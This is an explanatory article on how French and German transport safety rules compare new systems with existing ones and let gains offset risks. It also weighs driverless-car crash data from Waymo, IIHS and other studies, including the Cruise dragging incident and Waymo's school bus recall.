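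A project may also use different references for different subsystems, although STRMTG advises keeping the number small. Suppose metro A has a collective risk of 2.0 and an individual risk of 5.0, while metro B has 3.0 and 4.0. Each has a total of 7.0. A new metro that used B as its reference for collective risk and A for individual risk could have 3.0 and 5.0. It would match its reference for each risk, but its total of 8.0 would be worse than either existing metro's. Comparing systems piece by piece can therefore be less strict than comparing their totals. STRMTG asks projects with several references to pay particular attention to safety where subsystems meet, but that would not correct this problem.

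### Changes since the 2011 version

STRMTG published its first GAME guide in 2006, its second in 2011 and its third in 2022. It also wrote a separate guide for driverless road transport, which it updated in November 2025.

The 2011 rail guide already contained the restrictions on former drivers, collective risks and structural shortfalls in almost the same words, but other parts of the guidance have changed.

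| | 2011 guide | 2022 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety to match | That of the existing system or of comparable ones | The same, taking account of changes in good practice and of operating experience |
| Record of the reference system | Already in operation, with no known safety shortfall | At least two years in operation, with a favourable record |
| Explicit risk analysis | Mainly for innovations | For innovations, or whenever the project prefers it |
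| Trade-offs between types of accident | Expressly allowed, within limits | Not mentioned |

The last difference matters most for offsets. In 2011, STRMTG expected a project to prove its safety separately for each "feared event", its older term for a potential accident. If safety fell short on one or more of these events, the project could make *arbitrages*, or trade-offs, across a group of them, but it could not use individual gains to offset collective shortfalls.

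Under the 2011 guide, the invented metro could have argued that 3.5 fewer deaths from platform falls compensated for two more at the doors, because both are individual accidents. It could also have set one fewer death in collisions against the 1.5 deaths in fires, because both are collective accidents, but the project would still have had to deal with the remaining 0.5.

The 2022 guide no longer contains the sentence on trade-offs. STRMTG attributes the new version to the 2017 decree and to experience with recent projects, but does not explain the omission. Some trade-offs within each category probably remain possible, although STRMTG may have wanted to end them. If all trade-offs between types of accident were forbidden, there would be little point in a specific ban on exchanging individual gains for collective shortfalls. However, a designer who wants to set door deaths against platform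 falls can no longer cite a sentence that permits it, and would have to persuade the assessor and the inspectors.

### Germany's "same safety" rule

Germany uses similar words for a narrower comparison. Its main railway regulation is the *Eisenbahn-Bau- und Betriebsordnung (EBO)* (1967), which Omnilex reproduces with amendments up to 2019. Under section 2, railway installations and vehicles count as safe if they comply with the regulation and, where it has no explicit provision, with the recognised rules of technology. A railway may depart from those rules if it proves "at least the same safety" (in translation) as following them would have provided.

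This option does not extend to the regulation itself. For example, the EBO prohibits level crossings on main lines where trains may travel faster than 160 km/h. A railway could not keep a crossing on a faster line by proving that its warning lights made it just as safe. It would need an exception under section 3 from a ministry or a railway authority.

The EBO does not cover metros either. German law classes underground railways as tramways, as Bildungsportal Sachsen's *Zugsicherungssysteme im Nahverkehr (CBTC)* (2022) explains, and tramways have their own regulation.

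The German comparison is between a railway that departs from a rule and the same railway following it, which leaves little room for unrelated offsets. If a railway installs better signals and also wants a narrower path beside the track than the recognised rules recommend, it would have the better signals with either path, so they cancel out. Only a measure that makes up for the narrow path can help. Under GAME, by contrast, the reference can be an older system with worse signals, so the improvement can count.

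France's good-practice method has a close equivalent to the German rule. STRMTG lets a project depart from a voluntary standard if it justifies that its own requirements are equivalent. Austria's wording is looser. JUSLINE's *§ 3 EisbBBV Allgemeine Anforderungen* lets a railway depart from the state of the art if it can ensure safety and order "in another way", and does not explicitly require the result to be at least as safe.

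#### A narrow path in Kassel

A dispute in Kassel, Germany, over how close structures could stand to railway tracks shows how the rule works with real measurements. The city described its position in *Anlage zur Magistratsvorlage 101.16.1172*, an annex to a city government paper.

The normal minimum distance from the centre of the nearest track was 3.30 metres, made up of a 2.50-metre danger zone, where a passing train could hit someone, and a 0.80-metre path beside it. Germany's Federal Railway Authority stated in an opinion of June 2008 that the path could shrink to 0.50 metres where space was tight, which reduced the total to 3.00 metres. For anything narrower, the infrastructure operator would have to prove that it was just as safe.

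The authority thought that the operator could provide this proof by observing accident-prevention regulations. The city sceptically wrote that the proof could "allegedly" be provided. They disagreed about whether rules for people's behaviour could replace a few tens of centimetres of space, which is the same kind of exchange as STRMTG's operating measures for structural shortfalls. The dispute concerned one hazard at one place, and they argued about distances and working rules rather than a forecast of deaths.

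## How France applies the rule to driverless road transport

Article R. 3152-2 of the transport code applies GAME to driverless vehicles that share ordinary roads, which the 2017 decree on guided transport does not cover. The article closely follows the wording of the rail decree, but also requires the comparison to take account of "reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions" (in translation) on the route or in the zone where the vehicles will run.

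The article covers passenger services on predefined routes or in predefined zones, from shared shuttles to individual taxis. Article R. 3251-1 extends it to freight. According to the French carmakers' trade body (CCFA, 2026), France's provisions on automated driving took effect on 1 September 2022 and have applied to road freight since November 2024. Driverless lorries may not carry dangerous goods. The safety comparison excludes loading and unloading, but it includes accidents in which a lorry drives off and hits the worker who has just loaded it.

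STRMTG explains how to apply the article in two November 2025 guides on automated road transport systems (STRA). *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* gives the general method, and *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* gives the calculations. Both have the same legal status as the rail guide.

### Trade-offs in the application guide

Two of the rail guide's rules also apply to road transport. A project may compensate for a structural shortfall if it justifies the exchange, and it gets no credit for attracting people who used to drive.

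The section on what "globally" means omits the rail guide's ban on using individual gains to offset collective shortfalls. STRMTG does not explain why. The distinction may fit roads poorly, because the same braking fault can make a vehicle hit a lorry or a pedestrian. On rails, the first would be a collective accident and the second an individual one.

The road guide also expressly allows trade-offs across a group of feared events, in a sentence much like one removed from the rail guide in 2022. Those proposing a driverless bus service with the invented metro's figures could therefore argue that 3.5 fewer deaths in falls made up for 1.5 more in fires. They would still have to consider whether society would accept the fires, because STRMTG makes trade-offs subject to the "societal acceptability" of certain types of event.

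In its technical guide, STRMTG asks projects to mark any scenario that could kill a very large number of people, probably more than ten, and to analyse each one individually. Examples include a fire on a large bus in a tunnel more than 300 metres long and a collision between such a bus and a train at a level crossing. The numerical target stays the same, but the analysis may lead to extra measures, such as special operating rules or road equipment. A bus operator cannot ignore a tunnel fire just because the system's total risk is low, but the operator does not have to show that the risk of disasters is no higher than before.

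### Proof hazard by hazard

A project must normally prove its safety one hazard at a time, which limits trade-offs between hazards. It uses the same three methods as a rail project.

A project that uses a comparison must normally take another driverless road system as its reference, and it must show for each difference that safety has not declined. If a new shuttle has better brakes than its reference but cameras with a narrower view, the project must still address the narrower view. Each route also needs its own analysis, because STRMTG considers that no two routes are truly comparable.

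In a detailed risk analysis, the project can use a standard from another field if that standard fully covers the hazard. STRMTG suggests, for example, that the international regulation on buses could cover handholds for standing passengers. A fire with no staff on board is harder to cover, because bus standards are written for vehicles with someone on board to respond. The project would need to combine several standards or add its own measures, and justify the combination in an explicit analysis.

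An explicit analysis without a numerical target leaves little room for offsets. The project rates each dangerous situation by its severity, how often the vehicle encounters the conditions for an accident, and whether the people involved could avoid it. It must then reduce each risk to an acceptable level, except for a "tolerable" risk that it cannot reduce further without threatening the existence of the system. An explicit analysis with a numerical target instead adds up the risks from several dangerous situations.

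### Accident targets

STRMTG allows numerical targets for accident categories that have enough reliable data. An overall target sets the maximum rate for a whole category, such as collisions, in all the conditions where the system will operate. Where the data are detailed enough, the project can add specific targets for types within the category, such as collisions at intersections.

The targets are based on the number of accidents rather than victims, so a crash that kills eight people in a minibus counts the same as one that kills a single pedestrian. This is equivalent to an exponent of 0 in the earlier formula for weighting large accidents, well below even the 0.84 that Rheinberger estimated from people's preferences. The separate analysis of disasters therefore has to correct for the very low weight the targets give to accidents with many deaths.

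The technical guide starts with reference rates based on French police records of injury accidents from 2015 to 2019. The last two columns apply the guide's corrections to these rates. All figures are accidents per billion vehicle-kilometres.

| Type of road or service | Fatal, reference | Non-fatal, reference | Fatal, corrected | Non-fatal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.89 | 38.9 | 0.38 | 22.6 |
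| National roads | 7.92 | 91.8 | 1.58 | 62.4 |
| Other roads | 6.31 | 107 | 1.26 | 72.8 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 577 | 5.68 | 115 |

Police records miss many non-fatal accidents, so the project multiplies the non-fatal rate by 2.9 for motorways and by 3.4 for national and other roads. Urban public transport needs no such correction. The project then multiplies every rate by 0.2, because the reference should be a competent and careful driver rather than an average one, and because the European Union wants road accidents to fall over the coming years. On other roads, the non-fatal rate becomes 107 × 3.4 × 0.2 = 72.8.

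"At least equivalent" is therefore a much stricter requirement here than matching today's traffic. If a driverless taxi's own faults caused as many fatal collisions as happen now, the total would be five times its target. This makes the French targets stricter than Germany's positive risk balance.

The choice of reference rate affects the target almost as much as the correction does. The fatal rate for urban public transport is 4.5 times the rate for other roads, perhaps because buses run on crowded streets. A rate per vehicle-kilometre also does not account for a full bus carrying far more people than a car. If a driverless minibus with four passengers could use the bus rate, it would get a much looser target than a driverless taxi on the same street. Projects may combine the reference rates to suit their routes, or justify using other data, and the assessor must evaluate the resulting target.

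### Accidents that a careful driver could not avoid

The project then lowers its target by subtracting accidents that do not result from electrical or electronic malfunctions (which include software errors). Some of these accidents come from mechanical failures or mistakes by operating staff. Others could not reasonably be avoided even by a competent, careful driver, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Experts estimate the share to subtract, and the project later checks the estimate against experience in service.

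If the experts settle on 20 per cent, the fatal target for other roads drops from 1.26 to about 1.0. Without this reduction, a project could use the allowance for unavoidable accidents to cover errors by its own software.

The subtraction also means that the service as a whole may not be five times safer than current traffic. If the subtracted accidents remained as common as they are now, they would add 20 per cent of 6.31, or about 1.3 fatal accidents per billion km, to the 1.0 that the target allows. The total would be about 2.3, a little over a third of the present rate.

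An assessor could also leave a new hazard out of the calculation by classing it as unavoidable. Suppose driverless taxis brake more abruptly than human drivers, so other cars run into them more often. Each crash might still look like the other driver's fault. STRMTG partly covers this with separate requirements that vehicles behave in a way other road users can understand and keep to a speed consistent with surrounding traffic.

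### Adding up dangerous situations

A malfunction does not always cause an accident. A taxi that runs a red light will hit another car only if one is crossing at that moment and its driver cannot avoid the taxi. The technical guide therefore uses the formula

Σ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ target

where TFRᵢ is the rate of malfunctions that lead to dangerous situation *i*, and FRRᵢ is the probability that the conditions for an accident are present. STRMTG calls FRR the "risk reduction factor", but it multiplies the malfunction rate, whereas the factor of the same name at Alstom divides it.

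FRR is the product of two probabilities. The first, exposure, is the chance that the vehicle is in circumstances where the malfunction could cause an accident, and its standard values are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The second is the chance that the people involved fail to avoid the accident, and its standard values are 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In the guide's example of running a red light, exposure is 0.1 because another vehicle is arriving between 1 and 10 per cent of the time. The other driver has little chance of reacting, so the second probability is 1 and FRR is 0.1.

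Exposure must be 1 for a flaw that is always present. A vehicle that cannot drive safely in fog will meet fog sooner or later, so the rarity of fog cannot reduce the calculated risk.

#### A software update for driverless taxis

Suppose a driverless taxi service on other roads has a target of 1.0 fatal collisions per billion km. Accident data show that 30 per cent of fatal collisions happen at intersections, so the project team sets a specific target of 0.3 for intersection collisions. The team then plans a software update that makes the taxis better at detecting pedestrians and staying in lane, but worse at reading traffic lights. The table gives invented rates per billion km.

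| Dangerous situation | FRR | Malfunctions before → after | Fatal collisions before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a pedestrian between intersections | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 50 → 20 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Drifting into the oncoming lane between intersections | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 → 1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| Running a red light at an intersection | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 2 → 4 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.9 → 0.7 |

The update lowers the total and meets the overall target, but it still fails because fatal collisions at intersections rise to 0.4, above the specific target of 0.3. The project would have to limit red-light malfunctions to 3 per billion km, or reduce FRR, for example by choosing a route where the taxis meet less crossing traffic.

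Without data about intersections, the project could not have set the specific target, and the same update would have passed the numerical test. Because detailed accident statistics make offsets harder, a developer has a reason not to look for such data. STRMTG says only that a project "can" set specific targets, so an assessor may need to ask why one is missing.

The choice of exposure value could also reverse the result. If the project claimed that crossing traffic was present slightly less than 1 per cent of the time, exposure would drop from 0.1 to 0.01 and fatal collisions at intersections from 0.4 to 0.04. STRMTG tells projects to choose cautious values, record their reasons and check the values against the actual route. It also lets them replace the standard values with more precise ones where they have enough data, which would avoid such large jumps.

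The malfunction rates in the table, such as 4 per billion km, are closer to design goals than to measurements. The project divides each rate among the functions involved, and then between equipment that breaks down and functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, as when a system misreads a traffic light in low sun. STRMTG acknowledges that it speaks of a "probability" of such inadequacies only for convenience, and it expects projects to deal with them through analysis and testing.

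### Separate targets for fatal and non-fatal accidents

The same method applies separately to fatal and non-fatal accidents, and a project has to meet both targets. Subtracting 20 per cent from the non-fatal figure for other roads gives a target of about 58 per billion km. A different update that cut fatal collisions from 0.9 to 0.4 but raised non-fatal ones from 55 to 60 would fail, even though it would prevent one fatal collision for every ten injury collisions it added. If each added collision sent one passenger to hospital, the five extra injuries would count as an eighth of a death under the current British weights, and the update would easily pass.

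The separation is easier to defend in the other direction, because it stops a developer from justifying extra deaths with a large reduction in minor injuries. It still allows some increases, however, since a service with 50 non-fatal collisions per billion km could let them rise to 57 and stay within this target without any compensating gain.

The fatal target is also stricter than it looks, because the reference rates include only accidents in which somebody died, while the project must count any collision that *could* kill somebody in the worst reasonably foreseeable case. If half of such collisions were not fatal, a service that only just met a target of 1.0 per billion km would have 0.5 fatal collisions per billion km.

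### Dangerous places and basic requirements

All these targets are averages, and STRMTG warns that meeting an average does not excuse a project from dealing with a particularly dangerous place or condition. If most of the collisions happened at one junction on the taxi route, the project might have to change the junction's layout, even if the service met every target. If most were caused by heavy rain, the service might have to stop during heavy rain.

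Some requirements apply regardless of the calculated risk, unless a project justifies an exception. Vehicles must be able to stop even after a severe failure, and they must always obey the highway code, including at traffic lights. The taxi developer would therefore have to address the red-light problem even if it had no specific target for intersections.

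## Crash types that automated driving removes and adds

Germany's ethics commission required automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers, but left developers to work out how to prove it. They have had to choose a measure of safety, a human baseline and a margin for error, and these choices affect which hazards can offset others.

### Turning a positive risk balance into a test

The German carmaker BMW measures safety performance (SP) as the average distance between collisions:

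SP = *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the distance that a type of vehicle drives in a year, and *n* is its number of collisions of a given severity. An automated system has a positive risk balance if it drives farther between collisions than human drivers do.

The collision rate of human drivers varies from year to year. On German motorways, cars drove 591 million km per fatal collision in one year and 782 million km in another. BMW therefore sets its target at the average of several years plus two standard deviations. If the average were 700 million km and the standard deviation 75 million km, the target would be 850 million km. BMW recommends a further margin for errors in its data and simulations.

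The baseline also depends on which human crashes it includes. For an automated system that works on motorways at up to 130 km/h, BMW's baseline still includes crashes in which a human was driving at 180 km/h, because a car limited to 130 km/h would avoid them. Similarly, a system that never changes lanes gets credit for avoiding crashes during lane changes. This is reasonable if the aim is to count all the crashes a system prevents, but it means that a system can offset poor reactions in one situation by driving more slowly than people do.

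#### Offsets in a simulation

A new system has no crash record, so developers have to estimate which crashes it will remove and add before they sell it. BMW simulated an example motorway system that cannot change lanes. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car brakes gently to a standstill in its lane.

| Simulated situation | Change in crash risk compared with a human driver |
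|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | −57.3% |
| The speed limit drops ahead | −29.2% |
| The car passes a motorway entrance | −11.5% |
| The car reaches the end of a traffic jam, or a pedestrian crosses the motorway | No improvement or a slight increase |
| The car stops in its lane and the driver does not take over | Increase |
| Overall, weighted by accident statistics | −31.8% |

The system passes, although it makes some situations more dangerous. It also changes how often situations occur. Automated cars leave larger gaps in front of them, so other drivers cut in more often. If cut-ins became 50 per cent more common and each was 57.3 per cent less likely to end in a crash, crashes from cut-ins would fall by 36 per cent (1.5 × 0.427 = 0.64), much less than the figure in the table.

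The weights are less reliable for new hazards. A developer can use national accident statistics to find how often people crash into the end of a traffic jam, but not how often an automated car will stop in a motorway lane because its driver has fallen asleep. The developer has to estimate that frequency from its own system, and an optimistic estimate would make almost any increase in risk look negligible.

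#### Absence of unreasonable risk

A positive balance does not establish that a system is safe enough to release. Waymo, the American company that runs the largest driverless taxi service for which detailed crash data exist, assesses the two separately. Before release, it uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of "unreasonable risk". It then uses crash statistics to check the system's performance after release.

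Waymo assesses unreasonable risk by breaking down the system's possible hazards and setting acceptance criteria for them. Suppose a driverless taxi causes 80 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers but sometimes fails to recognise a lowered barrier at a level crossing. Its balance is positive, but an assessor could still find the risk at level crossings unreasonable, especially if a simple software change would remove it.

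A developer might also deal with every hazard it could identify and still find that its cars crash more often than human drivers, perhaps because of a hazard nobody had thought of. The two tests therefore work better together than alone.

### Waymo's crash record by type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed comparison, and is by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly.

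Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, based on 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas. This human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both the Waymo figures and the benchmark include every crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever was at fault.

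| Type of crash | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Injury crashes, Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
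| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

All of these changes are statistically significant. In total, Waymo vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

Waymo's overall rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was similarly low, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61 for human drivers, but the difference was not significant for two types. Waymo had 9 such head-on crashes, when 13 were expected, and 19 such secondary crashes, when 30 were expected. No type in either set of figures was more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

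#### Rear-end crashes

Rear-end crashes fell much less than most other types. The reduction was roughly 36 to 58 per cent, a range that allows for chance variation in Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes but treats the human benchmark as exact. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

This does not mean that Waymo's cars have more of them. A type's share of crashes changes according to

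change in share = change in the type's rate ÷ change in the total rate

Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes was 0.52 of the human rate, and its rate of all injury crashes was 0.18 of the human rate, so rear-end crashes made up about 2.9 times as large a share of its injury crashes as of human drivers'. Waymo had eliminated most of the other crashes, but a news report on its most common crashes could give the impression that it had created a rear-end problem.

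#### How much the benchmark matters

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the total reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. If the same correction was applied to each crash type, removing it would shrink the reduction in rear-end injury crashes from 48 per cent to about 23.

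Some correction is necessary because Waymo has to report even minor injuries to the federal government. But the 32 per cent figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The large reductions at intersections would remain under almost any plausible correction, while the size of the rear-end reduction depends much more on which correction is used.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but a driverless taxi often travels empty on its way to a passenger or a charging station. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, counting only the miles with a passenger would double its injury crash rate to 1.34 per million miles, which is still 64 per cent below the human rate. The choice between vehicle-miles and passenger-miles therefore matters on roads as well as on metros.

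### Independent analyses

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, carried out the most useful outside check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met or might have met this standard.

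Waymo was the only company with enough published mileage to calculate a crash rate. According to Smart Cities Dive, its cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports reductions of 81 per cent in injury crashes and 85 per cent in single-vehicle crashes.

Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. Abrupt braking may still cause some of the crashes in which Waymo's cars are hit, but other factors more than offset any such effect.

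Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. The gap may be smaller in San Francisco partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for where Waymo drove most.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers would have had two or three reportable crashes, so one crash more or less would have changed the result greatly. In Waymo's own later data, from 21 million miles in Austin, its injury crash rate was 84 per cent below the human rate.

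The method relies on a subjective judgment of what a reasonable person would report, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. It also relies on crash descriptions from the companies. IIHS took its human crash data from the police and its Waymo mileage from Waymo.

#### Comparing the mix of crashes

Other companies publish too little mileage data for a comparison of crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, instead compares the mix of crash types, using federal reports from all operators and a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024.

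Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, whichever definition of a reportable crash Jang used. The share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share for single-vehicle crashes and 0.23 to 0.46 times for turning crashes. In serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

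Waymo accounts for at least 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in this comparison, so the findings are only weak evidence about other companies. A language model classified the crashes, and its classifications matched the structured federal data only 74 per cent of the time. Jang's checks suggest that these errors do not explain the single-vehicle result. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the federal data provide no direct check on how well the model recognised them.

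An apparent new hazard can come from the way a company recovers its vehicles, as happened in Jang's data. Under one definition of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up more than ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. They counted as serious only because someone had towed the driverless car, and operators often tow a car that cannot restart by itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang ignored these tows, no serious reversing crashes remained.

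Results for one company may not apply to another. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier study of San Francisco, compared Waymo with its former competitor Cruise, which had driven fewer driverless miles. It also pointed out that its data had a separate category for pedestrians but counted collisions with cyclists and scooters as multi-vehicle crashes. A decrease in crashes between cars could therefore have hidden an increase in cyclist crashes.

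### Hazards that human drivers rarely create

The crash types in these studies come from databases of human crashes, so they suit hazards that automated cars share with human drivers, such as hitting a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues mention a crash, under investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A crash like this adds one to a category in which human drivers would have had 93 injury crashes and Waymo had 7.

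Other failures fit these categories poorly because they involve behaviour unusual for a human driver or because many cars make the same mistake.

#### The Cruise dragging

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. A human driver who had just hit somebody would normally stay where they were or get out to look.

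California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver later that month. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a fatal one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

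A crash count would barely reflect the dragging that made the Cruise case unusual. Waymo's method, for instance, classifies each crash by the worst injury anyone suffers at any point in it. If the first impacts had already seriously injured the woman, the crash would count as one serious-injury crash whether or not the robotaxi dragged her. The dragging would change the count only if it killed her, and even then it would not change a count that combines serious injuries and deaths.

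#### Chains, gates and similar barriers

Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because their older software could fail to avoid chains, gates and similar barriers. The company had recorded 16 such collisions, none causing injury, and had already updated the software. People recognise these objects easily, but a thin chain across a driveway gives a car's sensors little to detect.

None of these collisions would appear in a table of injury crashes. Some may not appear in wider comparisons either, because Teoh and colleagues did not count being struck by a parking gate's arm as a crash and excluded anything that happened off public roads. These exclusions are fair in a comparison with police records, which leave out the same events for human drivers, but they leave very little evidence on whether driverless cars have a particular problem with barriers.

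The gap may widen because, since June 2025, American companies no longer have to report as many minor collisions to the federal government. This makes the data more like police records but also removes some early signs of a new kind of failure.

#### Stopped school buses

In the United States, traffic must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In late 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped buses. They reported more cases after a first software fix, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December.

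Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses, but they make the mistake separately, for reasons such as impatience or distraction. Every Waymo car with the same software may misjudge the same situation. A successful software fix would therefore change the behaviour of the whole fleet, whereas fining one human driver will not change what thousands of others do.

Crash totals do not include cases in which a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child. An absence of injuries therefore cannot show that the problem is small until cars have encountered enough stopped buses with children at risk. Counting violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus would give a much earlier warning.

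#### Blocked roads and failures across a fleet

In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut there disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at some of those junctions and blocked traffic, and the company temporarily suspended its service. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The outage caused a surge of these requests.

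Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not delays its cars cause without a collision. If a stopped taxi held up an ambulance for five minutes and the patient died, the death would not appear in Waymo's crash rate or in the human benchmark.

A plain sum is also a poor measure of failures that happen together. A hundred cars that each stop for ten minutes on different days cause some annoyance. If they all stop in the same district during a power cut, they can block roads that fire engines need, when fires and medical emergencies may be more common. Multiplying the number of stopped cars by the average harm from one would underestimate the combined harm.

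### What a new hazard does to the balance

Even when a new kind of failure does cause injuries, it has little effect on the balance. Suppose driverless cars cause injury crashes of a type that human drivers never have, at a rate of *x* per million miles. With Waymo's figures, the balance stays positive as long as

0.67 + *x* < 3.77

so *x* can be almost 3.1. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars could injure people in about 840 crashes of an entirely new type and still have no more injury crashes than human drivers.

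Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3. One additional crash like the Cruise dragging would lower the reduction from about 95 per cent to 93, and 55 such crashes would eliminate it.

A stricter baseline would allow far fewer additional crashes. If a regulator multiplied the human rate by 0.2, as France does when it sets its targets, Waymo's limit would be between 11 and 12 serious crashes, and it could have at most 8 more. Even this stricter limit would be a very poor way to decide whether a car should be allowed to drag people.

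Percentage changes by crash type can still hide a new type of crash. An increase from zero cannot be expressed as a percentage, so a new type has to be counted in an existing category or in "all others". Waymo's injury crashes in "all others" fell by 85 per cent, and a reader who saw only that figure might reasonably conclude that nothing in the category had got worse.

### The case for deploying early

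The strongest reason to accept some new hazards is that waiting for safer automated cars also leads to deaths. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute whose model Waymo cites, found that releasing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

As a simplified example, suppose a service would replace 100 million miles of human driving a year. At the human rate above, those miles would involve 377 injury crashes. A first version that is 10 per cent safer would prevent 38 of them. If the developer instead waited three years for a version that was 80 per cent safer, about 113 injury crashes would happen that the first version could have prevented. Early release might also help the developer improve the software faster.

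The calculation assumes that early release does not delay the better version, which would prevent about 302 injury crashes a year. If a city banned the service after a shocking crash, and the ban delayed the better version by a year, the loss would be more than twice the benefit of the three early years. The end of the Uber and Cruise programmes suggests this is realistic. A developer that cares only about total harm therefore still has good reason to take rare, disturbing failures seriously.

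Some people think the public already pays too much attention to such failures. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road safety offices, said in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. He also said data from millions of miles are a better basis for judgement than a single viral video.

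A video of a Waymo car hitting a cyclist is almost no evidence of whether Waymo cars hit cyclists more often than human drivers do. But a video of a Waymo car driving past a stopped school bus may reveal a mistake that every car in the fleet would make in the same place. Such an incident can be good evidence of a defect, even though it is poor evidence of Waymo's overall safety.

#### Why a fixable failure is different

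The argument for early deployment compares releasing a system with not releasing it. When a developer knows about a defect and can fix it, a third option is to run the service with the defect fixed. Waymo's cars would prevent the same intersection crashes whether or not they stopped for school buses, so preventing those crashes cannot justify leaving the school bus defect in place. Germany's "same safety" rule for railways excludes unrelated gains for the same reason.

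The gains elsewhere matter while the developer is preparing the fix. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and a fix takes two months. If the regulator took every car off the road and passengers travelled the same distance with human drivers, there would be about 62 more injury crashes at the rates above. It would be better to keep the fleet running with a restriction, such as avoiding streets with school buses at pickup and drop-off times, as long as the restriction works and the remaining risk is small.

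A fix can also create new risks. Software that stopped for anything resembling a school bus might stop suddenly behind ordinary buses and cause rear-end crashes. The developer would then need to compare the old and new versions across all the situations the change affects, and a small increase in risk in one of them might be acceptable. But this trades the risks of the defect against those of its remedy, and a developer should not be able to avoid that comparison by pointing to unrelated crashes that its cars already prevent.

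## When the total falls but some people face more risk

Suppose a software update makes a driverless taxi less likely to hit the car in front but more likely to bruise its passengers by braking hard. Mostly the same people face the new hazard and benefit from the reduced one, so each of them can still be safer overall. Now suppose a different update makes the taxi less likely to hit other cars but more likely to hit cyclists. Total harm may fall by just as much, but the benefit goes to passengers while cyclists face more risk. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers total harm but raises the risk to an identifiable group.

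The braking update resembles a choice people often make for themselves, such as accepting the risks of an operation to avoid those of a disease. The developer can justify it to each passenger by pointing to that passenger's own gain. The developer can't justify the other update to a cyclist this way, because the cyclist gains nothing from somebody else's safer journey. For that update, the developer needs a separate reason why one person should face more danger so that others face less.

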